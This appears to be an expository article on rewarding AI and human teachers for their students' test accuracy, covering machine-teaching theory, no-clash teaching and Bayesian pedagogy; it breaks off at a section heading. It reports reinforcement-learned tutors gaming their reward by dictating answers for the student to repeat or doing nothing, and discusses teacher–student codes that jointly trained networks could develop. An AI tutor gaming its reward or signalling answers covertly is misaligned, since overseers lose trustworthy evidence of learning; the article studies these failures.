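# What an AI rewarded for its human students' accuracy learns to do

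## What it means to reward a teacher for its student's accuracy

One way to judge a teacher is by what the student can do after the lesson. In the simplest arrangement, a teacher gives a lesson, the student takes a test, and the teacher's reward is the share of questions the student answers correctly, called downstream accuracy. The teacher may be a person working for a bonus or, in most recent research, a computer program that changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The student may be a child, a chess player, a small neural network or a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Researchers have used this arrangement to choose examples for learners and to train mathematics tutors, and some have proposed it for teaching the people who must judge the work of AI systems.

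The rule is attractive because nobody has to write down what good teaching looks like. Teachers disagree about when to hint and when to explain, but a test score is a number, and a program can search for whatever raises it. However, understanding the subject is only one of several reasons a student might give right answers.

### The lesson as an optimization problem

The arrangement has a standard form in machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data so that a learner ends up where the teacher wants it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, wrote it as two problems, one nested inside the other. In slightly simplified notation:

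> Choose D to minimize Loss(θ) + η · Cost(D), where θ = A(D).

D is the lesson, which may be a set of worked examples, an explanation, or the teacher's side of a conversation. A is the student's way of learning, which turns a lesson into θ (theta), everything the student now believes or can do. Loss(θ) measures how badly a student in that state does on the test. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) defines a loss function as one that computes the distance between a predicted output and the actual one. If each answer is either right or wrong, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so the lowest loss is the highest score. Cost(D) is the length of the lesson or the effort it demands, and η (eta) sets how much accuracy the teacher would give up to reduce that length or effort.

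The student solves the inner problem by finding the θ that best fits the lesson, D. In the outer problem, the teacher compares lessons by how each would change the student. The teacher cannot set θ directly and can only choose D, so it needs a student model, meaning some idea of A.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how much the best lesson depends on that student model. A student has to learn the slope of a line through the origin from a single point, and the true slope is 1. Suppose the student is cautious and shrinks its estimates toward zero, so that from a point (x, y) it estimates a slope of xy/(x² + λ), where a larger λ (lambda) means more caution. If λ is 1, the student estimates a slope of 1/2 from the point (1, 1), which lies on the true line. From the point (1, 2), which does not, it estimates exactly 1. A student whose λ is 2 would estimate 2/3 from that same point. So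 the best lesson for one student may contain a false example, and it may mislead another student who learns only slightly differently.

The loss can measure how far θ is from a target, which is the knowledge the teacher wants to convey. (When the student must learn the target exactly and the teacher minimizes the number of examples, that minimum is called the teaching dimension.) Or it can measure the student's error on a set of test questions, without reference to a target. Rewarding accuracy uses this second form, so someone must choose the test questions, and the teacher has no reason to teach what the questions leave out. The formula also omits the teacher's intentions. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who feeds a spam filter misleading emails to change what it blocks is solving the same problem as a good tutor.

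### Reinforcement learning and the simulated student

If the teacher knows A exactly, it can sometimes calculate the best lesson. But nobody can write down A for a child or a large language model. Zhu and colleagues call such a student a black box, meaning that the teacher tries a lesson and observes only the result.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a tutor. Two language models, one as tutor and one as student, discuss a mathematics problem for at most 16 turns. The student model then writes several final answers, and the tutor's reward combines the share that are correct with a term for the quality of the tutoring. The tutor gets one number for the whole conversation,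 so the reward doesn't identify which sentences helped. For each problem, training runs eight conversations, compares their rewards, and makes the tutor's words in the better ones more probable and its words in the worse ones less probable.

Training a teacher this way takes a great many lessons. In a later project, *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) ran 256 conversations at each training step for a typical run of 100 steps, and had the student answer the test 16 times after every conversation. That makes 25,600 lessons and about 410,000 test answers, in 10 to 12 hours. At twenty minutes a lesson, the same run would take more than 8,500 hours of live pupils' time. Existing data on real learners is also sparse. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of essays by learners of English in which the median learner had written three, and it notes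 that gathering enough data on individual users typically takes months to years. A trainer can also return a program to the same starting point as often as they like to try a different lesson, which is impossible with a child who has already heard the first one.

Both tutoring projects therefore used a simulated student, a program that stands in for the learner during training. The student in both was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, and it was frozen, meaning that training never altered it. A frozen model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, so its "learning" consists of whatever it can do with the lesson text in front of it, and is lost when that text is removed. But freezing also prevents the student from developing shared habits with its teacher, though the teacher can still discover and exploit the student's quirks.

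Yang and colleagues require a simulated student to resemble a real one in two ways. It should give the answers, including the wrong ones, that a particular student would give, and it should change its answer when a tutor offers guidance. Existing simulators tend to do only one of these well. On chess positions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a given student, scored 0.23 for matching the student and 0.72 for responding to guidance. Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from records of real games, scored 0.45 and 0.27. Yang and colleagues' own simulator, trained on individual players' records, scored 0.51 and 0.91.

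The 0.91 deserves some suspicion because it measures how readily the simulator moves to the correct answer after guidance, and real pupils often keep making a mistake after hearing good advice. A simulator can therefore score well by being easier to teach than the person it represents. In favour of the approach, Yang and colleagues used their simulator to train a chess tutor, which human experts rated as more accurate and more personalized than one trained against GPT-5.4. However, the experts rated the tutoring and did not test what anyone learned from it.

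### What the reward pays for

"The student's accuracy" sounds like one quantity, but it leaves several decisions open, and each changes which lessons earn the most.

The first decision is which problem to test the student on. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used the problem the student had just discussed, so a tutor could earn the reward by telling the student the answer. Macina and colleagues used a variant with different numbers or a different story. For example, a student tutored on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, would be asked the same question about 34,034. The answer is now 50, so remembering 53 would not help. Success on a new problem with the same structure is called near transfer.

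It also matters whether the student can still see the teacher's words during the test. A language model reads its whole conversation before answering, so a student model that is tested at the end of the conversation can draw on everything the teacher said. Macina and colleagues replaced the tutor's words with "(hidden)" and left only what the student had written. The tutor then had to get the student to write out the useful reasoning itself.

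A test given right after the lesson cannot distinguish what the student has learned from what it is still holding in mind. A teacher can wait a week before testing human students, but delaying the test adds no information when the student is a frozen model, because the model has no memory that could fade. The training of these tutors therefore includes nothing like forgetting.

Finally, the reward can be the score itself or the improvement over a test taken before the lesson. Paying for the raw score favours teachers with able students and easy problems. Macina and colleagues used a normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the room there was to improve:

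> gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A student who rises from 25% to 40% has a gain of 0.20, and one who rises from 80% to 85% has a gain of 0.25, because the second student had much less room to improve. If accuracy falls, the gain is simply the difference between the two scores, with no division. The teacher must not be able to influence the earlier test, or it could increase its reward by making the student look worse at the start. Macina and colleagues measured starting accuracy before any conversation took place.

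### Three lessons with the same score

Suppose a tutor teaches a child to add fractions. The test has four sums: 1/2 + 1/5, 1/3 + 1/4, 1/3 + 1/7 and 1/4 + 1/5. Each sum has four answer choices, A to D, and the child gets every sum right. At least three different lessons could have produced this score.

In one case, the tutor has the child cut two pies into pieces of equal size, rewrite both fractions with a common denominator, and explain why halves and fifths can't be added as they are. The child can now add most fractions. This is understanding in a sense that a test can check: without help, the child can solve new and varied problems that the teacher did not choose, handle the exceptions, and explain the reasons.

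In another, the tutor drills the child to add the two bottom numbers to get the top and multiply them to get the bottom. For 1/2 + 1/5 this recipe gives 7/10, which is correct, as it is whenever both top numbers are 1. The child doesn't know why the recipe works or when it fails. This is answer-shaping, teaching that raises the number of correct answers on the tested questions without giving the student what they need to answer others.

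The last lesson has little to do with fractions. The tutor has seen the test and ends the lesson with four stories about Ben, Dana, Ana and Carl. The child has learned over many earlier rounds that the first letters of the names are the answers, and marks B, D, A, C. This is a code, in which examples or words tell the student the answer by convention and not by what they mean. Theorists of teaching call this problem collusion or a "coding trick". In a case given by Zhu and colleagues, teacher and student number all the possible rules and examples in advance, and the teacher then conveys rule 17 by showing example 17, whatever that example is.

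| What the child took from the lesson | The four test sums | Four fresh sums of the same kind | 2/3 + 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common denominators, and why | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 11/12, correct |
| The recipe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7/12, wrong |
| The first letters of the names | 4 of 4 | about 1 of 4, by guessing | a guess |

The tutor's reward is the same in every row. Testing the student on new sums of the same kind exposes the code, provided the tutor has not seen them, but not the recipe. Near transfer is therefore a better test than repeating the old problem, but it does not show that the student understands. Macina and colleagues had the same problem with their training signal, because their frozen student gained about as much when it copied the answer as when it worked the answer out.

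### Why the score can rise without the learning

Test scores are used to measure learning because the two are usually correlated, but that correlation holds among teachers who were not trying to raise that particular score. Once the score is the goal, a teacher does best by doing whatever raises it with the least effort, and some of those methods have nothing to do with learning. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Teaching fitted to the test resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data very well but does poorly on other data.

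Human teachers respond in the same way. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a programme in western Kenya that offered teachers prizes worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary if their school's pupils did well in the district exams. A lottery picked 50 of 100 schools for the programme, and the prize formula gave pupils who missed an exam a very low score. By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula, and about two-thirds of that lead came from more pupils sitting the exam. Exam scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but the estimated effect was close to zero on a separate exam that carried no prizes and consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers came to school no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions. The lead on the formula vanished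 in the year after the prizes ended.

The Kenyan estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant, so the trial may have missed some broader learning. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) reports a similar trial in India, where pupils of rewarded teachers did better on "conceptual" questions as well as "mechanical" ones, and better in subjects that carried no reward. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that skill with multiple-choice questions might explain part of this. Even so, the Indian result is a reason not to assume that rewarding scores must make teaching worse. Much depends on whether good teaching is also the easiest way to raise scores.

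A tutor in training can learn to earn the reward without teaching. While developing their tutor, Macina and colleagues saw it tell the student the answer and ask the student to repeat it. This put the answer into the student's turns, the only part of the conversation visible during the test. They also saw tutors say nothing of substance and collect the reward for progress the student made unaided. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors built on language models, adds that the simulated student can also inflate the score, for instance by simulating confusion that any hint will clear up, or by already being able to give the answer it is supposed to learn.

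To tell which result a teacher has produced, we need to know who the student was, exactly what was rewarded, what the teacher learned to do to earn the reward, and what the student could then do alone on questions the teacher had not chosen. The student matters because a frozen program, a network that learned alongside its teacher, and a schoolchild allow the teacher different shortcuts. Evidence of what students can do alone afterwards is scarce. Adak and colleagues examined roughly 88 studies of language-model tutors. Ten of them measured learning in humans, and only one of those ten tested for transfer to new material or for retention after a delay.

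## Teaching by the fewest examples, and how theory rules out codes

Suppose a student has to learn the threshold at which points on a line from 0 to 1 change from "low" to "high". The teacher knows the threshold, and the student's estimate must be within 0.01 of it, which gives a downstream accuracy of at least 99% on test points spread evenly along the line.

Zhu and colleagues use this problem to compare three ways of learning. A student who sees random points with their correct labels knows only that the threshold lies between the highest point labelled low and the lowest point labelled high. With n random points, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 examples. A student who can choose which points to ask about starts in the middle and halves the remaining interval with each answer. After seven questions the interval is 1/128 of the line,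 which is less than 0.01. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.62 needs only two examples, 0.616 labelled low and 0.624 labelled high. For an error of 0.001, the three methods need about 1,000, 10 and 2 examples.

The two taught examples work for any student who takes them at face value, even one who doesn't know that a teacher chose them. In other problems, the shortest lessons work only if the student shares a convention with the teacher, and theorists have had to decide which conventions to allow.

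### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

In this theory a concept is a set of items, such as all the high points, and a concept class is the collection of concepts among which the student must find the true one. A labelled example tells the student whether one item is in the concept or out of it, and a concept "fits" a set of examples if it agrees with all of them. Shinohara and Miyano in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns in 1995, defined a teaching set for a concept as a set of examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest concept:

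> TD(class) = the maximum, over all concepts c in the class, of min { |S| : c is the only concept in the class that fits S }

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives a small version of the threshold problem. The items are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and there are eleven possible thresholds. To teach that "high" starts at 9, the teacher shows that 8 is low and 9 is high. The two extreme thresholds take only one example each. For instance, "10 is low" means that no number is high. The other thresholds take two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2.

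A class's teaching dimension is the number of examples its hardest concept needs, so a single concept can make it large. Suppose a panel has m fuses, at most one of which has blown. If fuse 7 has blown, the teacher only has to show the student that fuse. If none has blown, the teacher has to show all m, because after m − 1 good fuses the last might still be blown. The teaching dimension is therefore m, although it would be 1 if the student knew that some fuse had blown. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) uses an abstract form of this example, in which the class consists of the empty set and every set containing exactly one item.

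The definition assumes a student who keeps every concept that fits the examples and never chooses among them. No finite set of examples can teach such a student an exact threshold on a continuous line, because infinitely many thresholds lie between any two points, so the teaching dimension is infinite. However, a support vector machine, a standard program for drawing a boundary between two groups, always puts the boundary midway between them. A teacher can therefore convey an exact threshold to it with two examples, one on each side of the threshold and equally far from it.

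Liu and Zhu therefore define the teaching dimension relative to a particular learning algorithm. They calculate it for programs that fit a line by choosing the settings that minimize the error on the examples plus a penalty for large values. One such program is ridge regression, the cautious line-fitter from the earlier slope example. A teacher can convey an exact line to it with one example if the line passes through the origin, and with two if it need not.

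The minimum number of examples needed to teach a support vector machine depends on the teacher's goal. When the boundary passes through the origin, one example is enough for the machine to classify every point correctly. Making its internal settings θ match the target exactly takes λ‖θ‖² examples, rounded up, where λ is the weight of the penalty and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared settings. With λ = 1 and ‖θ‖² = 5, that is five examples. A teacher rewarded only for correct answers has no reason to give more than one.

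### A code made of true examples

A teacher and student who can agree on a code beforehand can often use fewer examples than the teaching dimension. The simplest code is the one already described, in which example 17 stands for rule 17. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) mentions a more elaborate one, in which the teacher spells out a formula or a whole neural network through the choice of examples. Every label can still be true, because the teacher sends the message by choosing which items to show.

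A class of four concepts illustrates this. The items 1, 2, 3 and 4 are arranged in a ring, and the concepts are the four pairs of neighbours: {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. Any single example leaves two possibilities. "1 is in" fits both {1,2} and {4,1}, and "1 is out" fits both {2,3} and {3,4}. The teacher needs two examples, such as the two members of the pair, so the teaching dimension is 2.

Now suppose the teacher and student agree that item 1 stands for {1,2}, item 2 for {2,3}, item 4 for {3,4} and item 3 for {4,1}. One example is then enough to teach any of these concepts. To teach {4,1}, for instance, the teacher says "3 is out". This is true of both {4,1} and {1,2}, so the student needs the agreement to know which one the teacher means.

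In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a condition that rules out this agreement, and most later models of teaching satisfy it. The condition requires the teacher's examples to be true. Once they have led the student to the right concept, further true examples must not change the student's mind, because evidence for a concept should never count against it.

The agreement above fails this test. Suppose one student hears "1 is in", settles on {1,2}, and then learns that 3 is out, which is also true of {1,2}. Another hears "3 is out", settles on {4,1}, and then learns that 1 is in. The two students now hold the same facts, but the condition requires the first to answer {1,2} and the second to answer {4,1}, which is impossible if they follow the same rule.

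### The condition is the same as having no clashes

Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. T(c) is the set of examples the teacher uses for concept c, and L(S) is the concept the student chooses after seeing a set of examples S. Teaching succeeds if L(T(c)) = c for every concept. Goldman and Mathias's condition also requires that L(S) = c whenever S contains T(c) and every example in S is consistent with c.

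Two different concepts c and c′ clash if the lesson for each also fits the other, meaning T(c) fits c′ and T(c′) fits c. In the agreement above, {1,2} and {4,1} clash. The theorem is that a student who satisfies the condition exists exactly when no two concepts clash.

Suppose first that two concepts c and c′ clash, and let S be the set of all examples in their two lessons. Every example in S is true of c, and S contains T(c), so the condition requires the student to answer c. For the same reasons, it requires the student to answer c′. The student can't give both answers, so a clash always breaks the condition.

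In the other direction, suppose that no two concepts clash. Have the student look for a concept that fits the examples S it sees and whose whole lesson is part of S, and choose it. At most one concept can qualify. If c and c′ both did, T(c′) would be part of S and would therefore fit c, while T(c) would fit c′, so the two would clash. When S is just T(c), the student chooses c. Adding other true examples doesn't change that choice, because c still qualifies and no other concept can.

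Therefore, no model of teaching that obeys the condition can use shorter lessons than the best set of lessons without clashes. The theorem applies to lessons whose order doesn't matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call teaching with a set of lessons without clashes no-clash teaching, and the size of the largest lesson in the best such set is the no-clash teaching dimension. The requirement that examples be true also excludes the false point that works best on a cautious line-fitter, although a teacher could use such a point without any agreement with the student.

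### Conventions that pass the test

A slightly different numbering avoids the clash for the ring of four. Item 3 now stands for {3,4} and item 4 for {4,1}, so the teacher always names the member of the pair that comes first going round the ring.

| Concept | Classical lesson | Numbering with a clash | No-clash lesson | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 in, 2 in | 1 in | 1 in | 2 in |
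| {2,3} | 2 in, 3 in | 2 in | 2 in | 3 in |
| {3,4} | 3 in, 4 in | 4 in | 3 in | 4 in |
| {4,1} | 4 in, 1 in | 3 out | 4 in | 1 in |

"1 is in" still fits {4,1} as well as {1,2}. But the lesson for {4,1} is "4 is in", which doesn't fit {1,2}, so the two concepts don't clash. The same holds for every other pair of overlapping concepts. Concepts on opposite sides of the ring share no items, so they don't clash either. The no-clash dimension is therefore 1, while the teaching dimension is 2.

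A student who has never heard of the convention does not benefit from this improvement. After "1 is in", that student knows only that the concept is {1,2} or {4,1}, and a guess is right half the time. A student who has learned the mirror image, in which the teacher names the second member of each pair, does worse. This student answers {4,1} on hearing "1 is in", and chooses the wrong concept every time. The mirror image has no clashes either. Goldman and Mathias's condition guarantees that further evidence won't change the student's reading of a lesson, but it does not guarantee that the reading follows from the evidence. It therefore permits conventions that a human learner would have no reason to share.

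A more striking case uses two coins on a table, each under a cup and each showing heads or tails independently of the other. The teacher may lift one cup, and the student must then say how both coins lie. They can always succeed if they agree beforehand that the teacher will lift the left cup when the coins match and the right cup when they differ. The student sees one coin and works out the other from which cup was lifted. If somebody then lifts the second cup, the student finds what it expected, so the condition holds.

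This restates, with coins, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' lesson for the class of all subsets of two items. With m coins, the teacher can pair them up and show half of them, rounded up. A student without the agreement would have to see all m, because one coin carries no information about another.

The condition does limit how much a code can save. For any one coin, the possible arrangements fall into pairs that differ only in how that coin lies. In each pair, at least one of the two lessons must show the coin, since otherwise both lessons would fit both arrangements and would clash. Each coin therefore appears in at least half of the lessons, so the average lesson shows at least half of the coins.

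### Recursive and preference-based teaching

Several models lie between classical teaching, in which the examples must exclude every other concept, and no-clash teaching. Zilles and colleagues introduced one of them, recursive teaching, in 2011. As *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes it, the teacher finds the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, uses those sets as their lessons, removes the concepts, and repeats the process with the rest. Each lesson only has to distinguish its concept from the others not yet removed. The recursive teaching dimension is the number of examples in the largest lesson this process needs.

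The process removes the absurdity in the fuse example. In the first round, the teacher assigns one example to each concept in which a fuse has blown, then crosses those concepts off. Only "none has blown" remains, and it needs no examples because there are no other concepts left to rule out. The recursive dimension is therefore 1, while the classical one was m. A student who hears nothing concludes that all the fuses are good, since the teacher would have mentioned a blown one. People make this kind of inference all the time, so at least in this case the saving relies on a convention that a human learner might well share.

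Preference-based teaching, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a ranking to express the same idea. The student chooses the concept it ranks highest among those that fit the examples, and the ranking must not contain cycles. For finite classes, the number of examples needed in the worst case is the same as in recursive teaching.

These models differ from no-clash teaching in that they forbid circular preferences. To interpret the one-example lessons for the ring of four, a student must prefer {1,2} to {4,1}, {4,1} to {3,4}, {3,4} to {2,3}, and {2,3} to {1,2}. No ranking can satisfy all four preferences, and the recursive and preference-based dimensions of this class are both 2. A student who only ranked concepts by how likely or natural they seemed could therefore never arrive at the no-clash convention.

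*On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2022) discusses a class of 16 concepts for which three methods of teaching need different numbers of examples. Eight of the concepts are the possible subsets of three ordinary items. Each of these plain concepts has a twin that also contains a marker, an item found in no other concept. The teacher can convey any twin by showing its marker. To convey a plain concept classically, the teacher needs four examples: the three ordinary items and the absence of the twin's marker. In recursive teaching, the teacher removes the twins first, and three examples are then enough for the rest, while no-clash teaching needs two.

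An older model called subset teaching needs only one example for every concept in that class. To convey a plain concept, the teacher says that its twin's marker is absent. This is true of 15 of the 16 concepts, but it belongs to a smallest teaching set only for this plain concept. A student who assumes that the teacher mentions only what matters can therefore identify the concept. The lesson breaks Goldman and Mathias's condition, because the absence of a second marker is also true of the concept and would point the student to a different one.

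Mansouri and colleagues argue that the fault may lie in the condition rather than the lesson. They describe a teacher who asks a student to prove a theorem from premises A, B and C. The student finds a correct proof that uses only A and B, but begins to doubt it because the teacher presumably had a reason for mentioning C. Premise C is true but unnecessary, and nobody would accuse the teacher and student of cheating.

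They conclude that the field has no agreed definition of a coding trick, and they propose other requirements instead, including that no concept's lesson may be part of another's. On the coins, that requirement by itself restricts codes less than Goldman and Mathias's condition does. When there are many coins, the teacher has to show only 22 to 23 percent of them. This is about as few as any code could use, because shorter lessons would leave too few different lessons for each concept to have its own.

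The gap between recursive and no-clash teaching can also grow without limit. Simon considers a tournament in which every player meets every other and no match ends in a draw. Each player has one concept, which contains that player and everyone they beat. The lesson for Ana's concept is "Ana is in". This lesson also fits the concepts of the players who beat Ana, but their lessons do not fit hers, because she did not beat them. No-clash teaching therefore needs only one example per concept. Simon uses random tournaments to prove that the recursive dimension can grow roughly as fast as the logarithm of the number of players.

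This extra power makes lessons harder to find. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that deciding whether one example per concept is enough for a no-clash teacher is NP-hard. No known algorithm is fast on every large case of such a problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For recursive teaching, a fast algorithm can decide this and also produce the ranking.

### Is teaching ever harder than learning from random examples?

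Theorists usually measure how hard a class is to learn from random examples by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of items that the class can label in every possible way. In the ring of four, {1,2} contains both items 1 and 2, {4,1} contains only item 1, {2,3} only item 2, and {3,4} neither, so the VC dimension is at least 2. The dimension is exactly 2 because three items have eight possible labellings and the class has only four concepts.

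In classical teaching, even a helpful teacher can need far more examples than the VC dimension. The fuses have a VC dimension of 1, since no concept contains two blown fuses, but a teaching dimension of m. A teacher can also need fewer examples than the VC dimension. Zhu and colleagues note that two well-placed points are enough to teach a support vector machine any flat boundary in d-dimensional space, while the VC dimension of such boundaries is d + 1.

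Recursive teaching comes closer, but it too can need more examples than the VC dimension. The smallest case is a class of ten concepts that Manfred Warmuth discovered. Its five items, numbered 1 to 5, form a ring. Five of the concepts are the pairs of neighbours, such as {1,2}, and the other five add to each pair the item opposite it, as in {1,2,4}. The class has a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3.

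No one knows how far the recursive dimension can exceed the VC dimension. Hu and colleagues proved that a class with VC dimension d has a recursive dimension of at most 39.3752d² − 3.6330d. This bound is loose for d = 2, where it allows about 150 examples, although Chen and colleagues had already shown that six are enough. The same bound covers no-clash lessons, because they are never longer than recursive ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the known classes in which the recursive dimension exceeds the VC dimension and found none in which the no-clash dimension does too. For Warmuth's class, the no-clash dimension is 2. They left open whether the no-clash dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension.

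Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, set out to prove that the no-clash teaching dimension of a finite class never exceeds its VC dimension, d. In each round, they look for sets of d labelled examples that fit exactly one of the remaining concepts. Each such set becomes the lesson for its concept, and the concepts that now have lessons leave the list. If every concept eventually leaves, no two lessons clash, because each lesson rules out all the other concepts that were still on the list when the teacher assigned it. The method works on the paper's ten-concept example, where both dimensions are 2.

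The proof requires such a set to exist in every round, which is false because Warmuth's class has none even in the first round. The ring is symmetrical, so it is enough to check items 1 and 2, which are neighbours, and items 1 and 3, which are not. Each pair has four possible labellings, and every labelling fits two or three of the ten concepts. For example, "1 is in and 2 is in" fits both {1,2} and {1,2,4}. No two examples single out one concept, so the method cannot start. More generally, crossing concepts off in this way is a form of recursive teaching, so the argument would also show that the recursive dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, and Warmuth's class is a counterexample to that.

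Liu and Li therefore establish the inequality for classes on which their rounds run to the end. Another argument may still prove it for all finite classes. In October, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) described the general question as open and settled a special case in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. They take a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and let each concept be one point together with its direct neighbours. Two examples are always enough to teach such a concept without clashes, and the number needed never exceeds the VC dimension. Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) had earlier proved a limit of five in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*. They also point out that any finite class can be rewritten as a collection of neighbourhoods in some network, so a proof for every network would answer the whole question.

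### What the theory takes for granted

All of these lessons depend on the teacher knowing how the student learns. Zhu and colleagues show that if the teacher knows the student is a ridge regression but not how strongly it shrinks the slope toward zero, no finite lesson is certain to convey the exact slope. The teacher can reduce the uncertainty by giving a few examples, asking the student to predict a new one, and estimating the amount of shrinkage from the answer. This method still requires the teacher to assume the right kind of student, and human learners often do not fit the assumed model.

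The theory also assumes that the concept class is fixed and that both teacher and student know it. "Fuse 7 has blown" completes the lesson only if the student believes that at most one fuse can blow. A student who thinks that several may have blown still has to hear about the other m − 1. A real teacher seldom has a list of everything a student considers possible, and the student's list may not include the truth.

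Finally, a student succeeds by picking the right concept, and a concept is just the correct answer for every item. A successful student can therefore answer questions about items the teacher never showed, whether it found the concept by reasoning or by convention. Fresh questions would expose a code that passes along the answers to one particular test, but they would not expose the coin trick, because its student is right about the hidden coin every time. A better check is to give the same lesson to a student who was not part of the agreement. This check matters once teacher and student are neural networks that train together, because they can develop such a convention without anyone proposing it.

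## Teaching games with people: what learners infer from a helpful teacher

The coin trick works only if the teacher and student have agreed on it beforehand. People often do something similar without an agreement, by asking themselves why a helpful teacher would have chosen this example over another. If a colleague explaining the office coffee machine shows you one button, you will probably assume you can ignore the rest. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, wrote this kind of inference as a pair of equations and tested it on students. Preschoolers make the inference too, and it can stop them from discovering things that untaught children find by themselves.

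### Why it matters where an example came from

The equations build on Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

> P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis the student is considering, such as a concept, and d is the data (the example the student sees). P(h) is how strongly the student believed h before seeing the example, and P(d | h) is how likely the example would be if h were true. The sum is over every hypothesis the student considers, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

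Suppose a toy either only squeaks, h1 = {a}, or squeaks and lights up, h2 = {a, b}. A student who thinks these hypotheses are equally likely sees someone make the toy squeak. If that person pressed a part at random, which psychologists call weak sampling, the squeak was equally likely under both hypotheses, so the student should still give each a probability of 1/2. If the person instead picked at random from the functions that work (strong sampling), the squeak had a probability of 1 under h1 and 1/2 under h2, so the student's probability for h1 should rise to 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3.

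A teacher doesn't pick at random in either sense. Shafto and colleagues assume that the teacher chooses an example because of what the student will conclude from it, and that the student knows this:

> P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α
>
> P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the teacher favours the most convincing examples. If α is 0, the teacher picks a true example at random. If α is 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would leave the student twice as confident in the truth. If α is very large, the teacher always gives the most convincing example. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout their experiments.

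Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who chooses at random, work out what a student would conclude, work out what a teacher facing that student would choose, and repeat until the probabilities stop changing. In the first round of the toy example, a student who sees the squeak gives h2 a probability of 1/3, while one who sees the light is certain of h2. A teacher whose toy does both therefore chooses the squeak and the light in the ratio 1/3 to 1, and shows the squeak a quarter of the time.

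| Round | Chance that the teacher shows the squeak when the toy does both | Student's belief in "it only squeaks" after a squeak |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The chance keeps falling toward zero, and in the end a (the squeak) means h1 and b (the light) means h2, although both toys squeak. A student who is shown the squeak rules out the second toy because a helpful teacher would have shown the light for that one. This convention also meets Goldman and Mathias's condition, since the light doesn't fit a toy that only squeaks.

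The equations describe the conclusion the reasoning should reach. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people work through these rounds in their heads, and people may reach the same conclusion by a shorter route.

### The same equations permit a code

Now suppose both concepts, h1 and h2, include a and b and differ only on a third item, which the teacher cannot show. Nothing the teacher can show is itself evidence for either concept. But suppose the student slightly suspects that a hints at h1 and b at h2, and so expects a teacher with h1 in mind to show a 60% of the time and a teacher with h2 in mind to show b 60% of the time.

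A student who sees a now gives h1 a probability of 0.60. If α is 2, the teacher squares the student's beliefs before comparing them. The squared beliefs in h1 are 0.36 after a and 0.16 after b, so a teacher with h1 in mind shows a with probability 0.36 / 0.52, or 0.69. That probability rises to 0.84 and then 0.96 in the next two rounds. By then a is an almost perfect signal for h1, and the student is nearly always right about an item that nobody has shown. If the initial suspicion had pointed the other way, a would have become an equally reliable signal for h2.

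With α at 1, the suspicion stays at 0.60. A suspicion of any other strength would also stay where it started, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. The formal condition against codes would rule out the near-perfect signal because the two lessons clash, but these equations don't include that condition.

Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the equations usually have several solutions. They choose one by starting from random sampling, as if there were no teacher. For the two concepts above, random sampling makes a and b equally likely whichever concept is true. The student learns nothing from either, the teacher has no reason to prefer one, and they never develop a code. The same starting point excludes the one-example convention for the ring of four, in which the teacher always named the first member of the pair. That convention also solves the equations, but a student who starts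 from random sampling treats both members of a pair as equally likely choices and never arrives at it.

This safeguard depends on both parties starting from the same neutral expectation. When α is above 1, the neutral solution for the two concepts is unstable, and any small departure from it grows into a code.

### The rectangle game

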